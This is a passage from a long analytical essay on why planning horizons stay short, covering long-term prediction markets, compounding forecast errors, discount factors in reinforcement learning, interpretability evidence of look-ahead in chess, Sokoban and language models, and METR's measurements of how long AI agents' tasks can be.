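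Hanson acknowledges that long-term markets may have special problems, though he does not name them. An obvious one is that traders' money would be tied up for decades. Say the contract costs 30 cents and a trader with better information knows the true chance is 60%. If she buys it, she will double her money on average, but her yearly return depends on how long she has to wait.

| Years until the contract pays | Average yearly return |
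|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1.4% |

A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere will not correct this price if the payout is more than about 14 years away. At that rate, even a contract that pays $1 for something certain to happen in fifty years would sell for only about 9 cents.

The market could reduce this problem by investing the stakes in shares until the contract pays. The trader would then earn the return on shares plus 1.4% a year. But the market has to last fifty years. If it has a 2% chance each year of collapsing and losing the stakes, it has only a 36% chance of lasting that long, and her expected doubling becomes an expected loss of more than a quarter.

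She might also sell early. If other traders came to agree with her within three years and the price rose to 60 cents, she would earn 26% a year. That requires new evidence in that time. For a reservoir, such evidence would often arrive as engineers measured rainfall and the city grew, but some questions about the distant future stay open for decades.

Even a market that solved these problems could recreate Stein's problem. If the planner's career depended on the contract's price, she would have reason to shift money from things traders could not see to things that impressed them. She might, for example, build a large dam but neglect to inspect the pipes.

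## Why short plans often beat long ones

An agent can care about the distant future and still do better by planning only a little way ahead. Errors build up in long forecasts, and long plans provide few chances to learn from experience. Selection for agents that reach distant goals may therefore favor short planning horizons.

### How forecast errors build up

Suppose each step of a plan depends on the one before, and an agent predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95. The chance that it predicts all 10 steps of a plan correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For a 50-step plan, the chance is about 0.08.

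| Steps | 95% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

To forecast five times as far with the same reliability, the agent has to make about a fifth as many errors per step.

An agent can avoid relying on the whole forecast by acting, observing the result and planning again. If a wrong prediction spoils only one step, an agent that replans after every step gets 47.5 of 50 steps right on average, while one that sticks to its original plan gets about 17.5 right before its first error throws it off course.

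Replanning also reduces the value of looking far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a program that replans after every step of a simulated control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experiment varied how far ahead the program planned without changing its model of the task. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the usual six, and planning took three to five times as long.

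A controller may not need to look far ahead, even when its forecasts are accurate. For certain control problems, *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) proves that a controller that replans at every step of a T-step task needs to look only about log T steps ahead to keep its total loss within a fixed amount of the minimum, however long the task. If 10 steps of forecast were enough for a task of 100 steps, about 20 would be enough for one of 10,000.

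### The best horizon for an imperfect model

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out how far ahead an agent should plan when it has learned about the world from limited data. They use two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the agent's goal and sets how much the agent values later rewards. The planning factor is used only to calculate which actions to take, so lowering it shortens how far ahead the agent plans without changing what it wants.

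In their analysis, the agent has tried each action in each state n times and estimated how likely each result is. It then finds the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that would be best if those estimates were exact. The planning loss is how much worse this policy does in the real world than the best possible policy, with both judged by the evaluation factor.

Let H be the effective horizon of the planning factor and H* that of the evaluation factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

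R(H* − H) + 2RH² √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that could be best, depending on how the world works.

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The table gives the bound for an evaluation factor of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1. It assumes that the square root equals 0.01 with the original data and, for simplicity, that N is fixed.

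| Planning factor | Effective horizon | Bound with original data | Bound with 4 times the data | Bound with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 92 | 91 | 90.5 |
| 0.96 | 25 | **87.5** | 81.3 | 78.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | **75** | 62.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 100 | **50** |

The horizon that minimizes the bound doubles each time the amount of data quadruples. These figures are loose upper limits on the loss, since the agent in this example could never lose more than 100. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated that for small random problems, the bound is lowest at the full horizon only when there are more than 900,000 observations of each action in each state. The bound is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

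Long plans are so sensitive to errors partly because more policies could be best. With a planning factor of zero, only one policy can be best, which is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. As the factor approaches 1, almost any policy could be best. The planner picks whichever policy looks best in its model, so it tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates, as an organisation does when choosing between project proposals. Having more candidates makes this worse.

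Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The evaluation factor was 0.99, but even with the most data, the best planning factor averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. In almost every problem, the best factor was higher with more data.

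Those horizons are probably shorter than most real tasks require. In the random problems, each action can lead to any of five states, so the effects of an early choice fade quickly. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) point out that if actions don't affect which state comes next, an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward.

The same pattern appeared when Jiang and colleagues gave a program an accurate simulator but limited time to explore possible futures. The task, in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, usually lasted hundreds of steps. The program did best when it looked an intermediate distance ahead, no more than 20 steps, and the best distance increased as it sampled more futures.

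An agent can also find a good horizon by trial and error. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into parts, planned with a model built from some of them, and tested the resulting policy on a model built from the rest. Choosing the planning discount factor this way worked almost as well as knowing the best one for each amount of data. Selection could work similarly if agents with different horizons compete and the most successful remain. When the agents' models are poor, those with short horizons would remain.

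A short horizon is only one way to avoid trusting a model too much. Arumugam and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by planning as if some of the agent's actions would be random, which penalises policies that work only if everything goes as predicted. The best amount of randomness also fell as data accumulated. A competitor with a flawed model might therefore keep a long horizon if it allowed for the model's errors another way.

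### When the agent cannot see everything

Planning far ahead can also be pointless when the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems, each with ten states, and made some states look identical to the agent. For each version, they found the discount factor above which raising it further no longer changed the best policy. This threshold tended to fall as more states looked alike. When all ten looked the same, the agent's best policy was to choose the action with the best immediate reward.

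They then trained programs to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest factor worked best, as expected for a task that rewards keeping the pole up. With moderate noise, some lower factors did better than the highest. With heavy noise, no program learned the task.

### Discount factors in machine learning

The pole-balancing programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Many such programs have no model of the world and just learn how much reward tends to follow each action. The discount factor sets how far into the future those estimates count reward, but the program need not represent any future event.

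Designers often choose a lower discount factor than the task calls for because it makes learning work better. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop and scored it on its total undiscounted reward. A factor of 1 would match that goal, but training worked best at about 0.99. Lower factors made the robot short-sighted, and higher ones made learning unstable. *AdaGamma* (2026) reports that most methods still use a fixed factor, and that high factors require reliable long-range estimates, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data.

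*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this difficulty to the way programs estimate later rewards. A common method updates the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next, so an error near the end of a task spreads back towards the beginning. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated combination lock of up to 4,096 positions. A correct choice moved the program forward one position, and a wrong one sent it back to the start.

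One program updated its estimates one step at a time and another 64 steps at a time. On a lock with 4,096 positions, information from the end has to pass through 4,096 updates in the one-step program and 64 in the other. The errors in individual updates were similar, but the one-step program's final estimates were much worse, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer.

More data did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues trained standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps for four hard robot tasks, and none could do all four. A network 35 times larger improved results on some tasks but did not master them. Methods that took longer steps between estimates, or divided the task into intermediate goals, did much better, though none fully mastered all four.

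Dividing up a task lets a program reach distant goals with short plans. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), a method that planned through waypoints with a discount factor of 0.99 outperformed a standard method, even when the standard method's discount factor was raised from 0.99 to 0.999. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports good results from making each decision last several steps. If a decision lasts ten steps and the discount factor is 0.95 per decision, the factor per step is 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.995. The effective horizon is then about 195 steps but only 20 decisions.

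### Two trials in a century

In a century, an observer can watch a hundred consecutive trials of a one-year plan but only two of a fifty-year plan. Suppose one way of planning succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and the observer picks whichever has succeeded more often, tossing a coin if they tie. The observer will pick the better one more than 99% of the time after a hundred trials of each, but only 65% of the time after two trials of each, compared with 50% by guessing.

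Running trials side by side helps only partly. If fifty cities each tried two fifty-year plans in a row, they would produce a hundred results in a century. But the results would arrive in two batches, so other cities could copy the successful plans only twice. If a one-year plan gives its users a 10% advantage each time, their numbers relative to their rivals grow 117-fold in fifty years. A fifty-year plan would need to produce that gain in a single trial to spread as fast.

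Learning from complete outcomes has a similar drawback in machine learning. Tessler and Mannor describe methods that make small changes to a program, run each version to the end, and favour the changes that produce the most total reward. Like natural selection, these methods can optimise for an undiscounted goal directly, without the instability that comes with high discount factors, but they generally need a lot of experience because every comparison requires complete runs.

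Tessler and Mannor propose giving a short-sighted program different rewards. They prove that for any discount factor above zero, there is a substitute reward that ranks complete runs in the same order as the real total does. In one example, a program loses a point for each step towards a goal but only half a point for each step in a puddle. If its discount factor is below about 0.7, it stays in the puddle and ends with −11 points, when the best possible score is −6.5. With the right substitute reward, the program would reach the goal with the same discount factor.

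This supports Christiano's explanation of animals' short-sighted drives. However, Tessler and Mannor's program learns its substitute reward by comparing complete runs, so learning it still requires waiting for long-term results. Evolution had millions of generations to compare such results, but organisations making fifty-year plans have had very few chances to do so.

### Where a short horizon fails

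A short plan can also do much worse than a long one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a problem in which a greedy action earns one point at every step and a patient action earns nothing. If the agent has ever chosen the greedy action, it receives a large penalty just after its planning horizon ends. Suppose the horizon is 11 steps and the penalty is 1,000 points. The greedy policy looks best to the agent, with 11 points, but it scores −989 once the penalty is included, while the patient policy scores zero. Since the penalty could be any size, there is no limit to how bad the short-sighted policy can be.

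Replanning would not help here. The agent would see the penalty after a step or two, but a single greedy choice is enough to incur it. Replanning works when the agent can still correct its mistakes, so a short horizon is most dangerous when an early choice is irreversible. For example, residents of a town built on a flood plain may foresee a flood well before it comes and still be unable to move the town.

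More data would not help either if the agent never connects the early choice with its result. In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, the first action alone decides whether the agent eventually gets a reward. The learner's recordings all begin after that action and end before the reward, so good and bad choices look identical however many recordings it has. Shortening the horizon is safe only if short stretches of experience are enough to identify the best policy.

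The examples are artificial and do not indicate how common such traps are. But they show that selection may fail to correct short-termism, because patient agents may die out before the greedy ones suffer the penalty.

A short horizon can also discourage an agent from learning. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a program that values information with one that considers only reward, on tasks where both could make several observations before deciding. With a discount factor of 0.9, they behaved identically because the benefit of further observations came too late to affect their choices. With a factor of 0.99, the program that valued information succeeded 7 percentage points more often on a diagnosis task and 22 points more often on one that involved finding the best of several options. Agents with short horizons may therefore never collect the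 information that would make longer planning worthwhile.

### Better models should lengthen plans

If model errors keep plans short, the best planning horizon should lengthen as models improve. Experience with related tasks can have the same effect as more data on the task itself. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and uses what it learned from earlier ones to improve its model of the next. Their analysis implies that the agent should plan further ahead as it completes more tasks, and that doing so helps more when the tasks are more alike.

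Keeping the horizon short after the model has improved leads to growing losses. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) studies a controller that learns about a system while running it. If the horizon is fixed, the controller's total loss keeps growing at a steady rate even once its model is perfect. If the horizon grows roughly with the logarithm of the time spent learning, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The horizon grows slowly in this case, since squaring the learning time only doubles it.

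Designers can also reduce the number of predictions in a long forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs that predicted one step at a time mostly did best with horizons of one or two steps, while a model that predicted a whole sequence at once suffered much less from compounding errors. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), predicting the result of several actions together made forecasts of more than 100 steps usable. A model that predicts ten steps at a time needs ten predictions for a 100-step forecast. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 60%, compared with 0.6% for a hundred separate predictions. Predicting ten steps together is usually harder than predicting one, so the real gain would be smaller.

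The planning horizon can also vary with how accurate the agent's model is in its current situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposed planning further from states where the model's accumulated errors are small. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train 100 models on the same recorded data, then let a program practise in simulations based on their predictions. Each simulated run stops when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do for situations in the data.

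These runs often lasted between 64 and 512 steps, far longer than usual. When Ni and colleagues made the program stop its runs at a lower level of disagreement, its average score on 12 sets of simulated walking data fell from 80 to 23. Each run ends with a guess about all later rewards, and these guesses tend to be too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess has a weight of 0.90 after ten steps but only 0.08 after 256, so longer runs depend on it much less.

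Long runs did not make Ni and colleagues' program better overall than its competitors. The best competitor, which was designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, averaged 84 on the same walking data. On a set of maze tasks where the data covered few situations, Ni and colleagues' program averaged 29 and the best comparable competitor averaged 65. Long planning helped where the models were reliable, but poor data still limited its results.

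Competition could also shorten the most profitable planning horizon, even for firms that are getting better at forecasting. A firm's model of its market includes its rivals, so its old observations become less useful if those rivals start to change their behaviour faster.

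## How far ahead trained neural networks compute

To support his claim that long-range planning is hard, Hanson writes in *Long Views Are Coming* that machine learning systems selected for end-of-game outcomes "much prefer" to achieve them by reacting to current stimuli. He gives no examples, but researchers can test this claim because they can record and change every number a neural network computes in reaching a decision, which they can't do with a squirrel or a firm.

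A chess network without look-ahead might have learned that attacking two pieces at once with a knight usually wins one of them, and so play that attack whenever it can. A network with look-ahead represents later moves internally and uses them to choose its current move. Both might play the same move, so we cannot tell from a network's games alone whether it looks ahead.

### Reading a network's activations and changing them

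A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for information about later moves in a game by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. If a probe can predict what the network will do ten moves later, the activations contain information about that move.

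But the network may not use this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, though producing it takes no planning. The probe itself might also compute the later move from information about the present position encoded in the activations. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes simple and checking that they do better than similar probes trained on the raw input.

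Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes as it would if they held a plan. They may set the activations to zero, strengthen them, or replace them with activations from a run on a slightly different input (activation patching). As in the test of the farmer who saves seed, the present situation stays the same and only the expected future changes.

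These methods are better at detecting look-ahead than at ruling it out. A simple probe will miss a plan that the network stores in a complicated form, and a large intervention can disrupt the network so badly that its output is uninformative. Researchers also have to guess what a plan would look like before they can search for one.

### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they switched the search off and examined only the network that proposes moves. The network receives the board once, passes it through 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

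From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black can only reply by taking it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. In puzzles where the network found a single best line, a probe could read the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

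For the causal test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. In a middle layer, copying the activations for the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would on average have reduced it only to 37%.

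They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose positions where it was most likely to. They kept only 2.5% of the original puzzles, mainly because the weaker network could solve many of the others. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence was weaker in the kept puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

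In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for traces of moves further ahead in the same network. Counting both players' moves, he found them up to the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes of a random network.

Cruz also found that the network's method depends heavily on the type of position. The component that carries information back from later moves matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves go to different squares, no single component of this kind matters much. Some components behave differently when checkmate is near.

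A general planning method would not need to treat these positions so differently, so the network may partly be matching patterns it learned for familiar tactics. Two other results are harder to explain as pattern matching. The same component also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. And in 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The network seems to have learned several specialised methods that each work out consequences a few moves ahead.

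Leela differs somewhat from the kind of system Hanson had in mind, because its network learns partly by predicting which moves the full engine's search will choose. Training therefore rewards look-ahead at every move, as well as through the result of the game.

### Plans of fifty steps in Sokoban

Networks that play Sokoban have no search algorithm to imitate. In this puzzle game, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In a typical set-up, the network earns 10 points for finishing the puzzle and 1 for each box it places on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. Its designers give it no model of the game's rules.

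In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that runs its three layers three times before each move and solves more box-pushing puzzles when given extra computation at the start. This suggests planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that such a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced paths from boxes to targets.

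As the network computed, Bush and colleagues watched these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one puzzle, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into the activations, the player followed it.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) measured how far ahead such plans reach. A probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the network's activations sent a box in at least one new direction in 82.5% of cases. Editing the player's predicted path worked in only 20.7%, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

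The player also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle. Each of these steps loses 0.1 points, but the network's plan changes 60% faster during them than at other times. On puzzles where placing the first box could block the rest, the network tended to push that box about four steps too early. Giving it six extra rounds of computation before the first move prevented this. Training apparently produced the pacing because it gave the network time to improve its plan before doing anything irreversible.

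*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found where the network stores its plan. Some groups of activations form grids that match the board, and each grid marks the squares where a box or the player will move in a particular direction. Some grids cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a grid for later steps stores the second move until the first is over.

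Erasing what 59 of these grids carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other grids cut it by 10.5%. The number of grids does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut the share by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend its paths, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

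It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares complete plans and picks the best. The 2024 study found no sign that the network scores rival plans, but reported this negative result with little confidence. The 2025 study found that stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them, which could select a plan without scoring any.

Sokoban is a clear counterexample to Hanson's remark. Training rewarded results that arrived dozens of steps later, and the network learned to form internal plans dozens of steps long. But the game suits planning unusually well. The whole board is visible, the rules never change and nothing moves unless the player moves it, so forecast errors have little chance to build up. In chess, where an opponent can interfere, researchers have found look-ahead of only a few moves, and nobody has measured how much of Leela's strength in ordinary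 positions depends on it.

### Why predicting the next word can reward preparation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training adjusts its parameters to give each next token in human-written text a higher probability. This seems to encourage complete short-sightedness, since each prediction is scored only on the next token.

However, the model also uses its activations from earlier positions when it predicts later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how this can reward preparation. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error at position j and θᵢ the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The adjustment that training makes for position i depends on

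∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all later positions j

The term before the sum rewards computations at position i that help predict the next token, and the sum rewards those that reduce errors at later positions, even if they are useless at position i.

Wu and colleagues call such computation pre-caching. They use the term breadcrumbs for activations that help predict the next word and also happen to help later predictions. For example, to predict the next word in a recipe, a model needs the information that the text is a recipe, and the same information will still be useful twenty words later.

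To tell the two apart, they trained some models without the sum, so that training could not reward pre-caching. They first used an artificial task in which a number computed at one position had only about a 10% chance of being needed in the next ten positions. A model trained the ordinary way learned to compute the number anyway, with an error of 0.096. A model trained without the sum had an error of 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

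Real text gave a different result. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the sum. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit of using earlier text. The gap between training with and without the sum grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That is small by present standards, so later work had to look for planning in larger models.

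### How quickly information about later words fades

How far ahead a language model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through random networks of points. They measured how much information the activations before the first output token contain about the activations that determine each later token. In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens.

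In the path-finding task, the information shared between early activations and later choices stayed high. On short paths, the early activations revealed more about the second intermediate point than about the first, as we would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct path that the model did not output as about a dead end. On longer paths the ratio was only about 1.5. This method measures shared information, not whether the model uses it, so it cannot establish that the early activations caused the later choices.

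Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that a model's activations can also carry more information about later output as the model writes. They prompted two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to list random human heights. Activations predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list got longer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is initially uncertain what kind of answer should follow a human-written prompt, and that its plan becomes more stable as its own text accumulates. The improvement may have a simpler explanation. The models always chose the most likely token, which can make lists repetitive, and later numbers in a repetitive list are easy to predict from earlier ones even if the model has no plan.

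### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, by which a model plans for a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model to write it later and also shapes the words leading up to it. Completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" requires a little planning, because the model has to write "an" first.

All the Qwen-3 models tested, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, were good at choosing "a" where it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it should have. The smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped models that had failed.

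Rhyming verse requires planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen recount that Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before starting the next line, the model represented the word "rabbit", and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

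The Qwen-3 models seldom plan this far. They write most of the second line largely independently of its ending, then get the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the representation of that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The exceptions were mostly short phrases such as "in the night".

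Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. It finished with "a crunchy habit", but its representation of "habit" affected only the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma because it would need a "1" several tokens later to sort a list by its second column. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. The researchers left some cases undecided, such as when the later word already appeared in the prompt.

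Larger models do not always plan more. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the break between the lines could predict the coming rhyme well. But replacing the activations there changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, which then produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded, because they kept referring back to the last word of the first line. Probes alone might have suggested that all three had a plan ready at the line break.

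Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways of reducing their errors. When a model trains on human text, planning badly also doesn't change the words it has to continue from. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an". A model that learns from the results of its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen expect that kind of training to encourage planning more.

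### How many steps a model can plan without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how deep such planning can go with a puzzle in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees all the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point after the centre on that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model can do better than guess only by tracing the connections. It must answer immediately, without writing down intermediate steps.

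Xu and colleagues count each point along a branch as one step. They credit a model with a given depth if it reliably beats guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Extra training on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Extra training on the puzzle | 5 |
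| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

An enormous increase in model size therefore added only a few steps. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 further, so its true limit may be higher. Newer models may also do better.

The limit seems to come mainly from how the models learn. Each model trained on puzzles of a single depth and improved only if it got the final answer right, so tracing half of the branch did not help it learn. Models that trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that learned to solve five-step puzzles could then solve some with up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small networks handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems.

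Natural selection faces the same difficulty. It cannot favour the beginnings of an eight-step plan unless planning three or four steps already brings some benefit. Selection can lengthen horizons gradually if each slightly longer plan brings more benefit, but it may never start if only the complete plan brings any.

### Planning on the page

A language model runs its layers once for each token, which limits how many steps it can compute before producing that token. If it writes out an intermediate result, it can use that result on the next pass and continue from there. The Sokoban-playing network similarly gains computing time by walking in circles.

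When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their path from the end point back to the centre, the models solved the study's longest puzzles, which had 20 steps, after only 20 training updates. Each written step was an easy task that training could correct separately. A model that plans this way can extend its planning horizon by writing more. Tests that examine the inside of a single pass will miss most of such a plan, because it is in the text.

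Hanson's remark therefore fits language models best when they must answer immediately. Even then they do more than react, but their internal plans usually cover a few words or steps, and planning further may help little on ordinary text. In Ma and Rui's tests on general text, probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The remark fits much less well when a model can write out its reasoning, as models that work on a task for hours or days routinely do.

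A written plan could still have no effect on what the model does. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that this is less of a concern when a task is too hard to do in a single pass, because the model then needs the written steps to reach the answer.

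## How AI agents handle long tasks and delayed rewards

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and keeps working until it finishes a task or gives up. Agents do much of their planning in writing, so we can learn more about long horizons from their behavior over a whole task than from the computation behind a single word. Researchers have measured in some detail how well agents manage long tasks, but they have much less evidence on whether agents care about later outcomes.

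### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares agents with skilled professionals on tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR then fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the human working time. An agent's task-length horizon is the working time at which that chance is 50%.

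METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, and if it continued, a horizon of 40 hours would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

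METR's usual curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, α is the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) hours. Raising α by β doubles the horizon, so steady gains in ability on this scale produce exponential growth in the horizon.

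If β is 0.6 and an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, it would complete about 35% of 80-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about eight hours or less, so someone who needed that success rate could give it a day's work but not a week's.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. More skilled people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the growth rate too. The data are weakest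 for the longest tasks because, according to Faisal, most human times in the new set are estimates.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete may be a larger advance at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller advance than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

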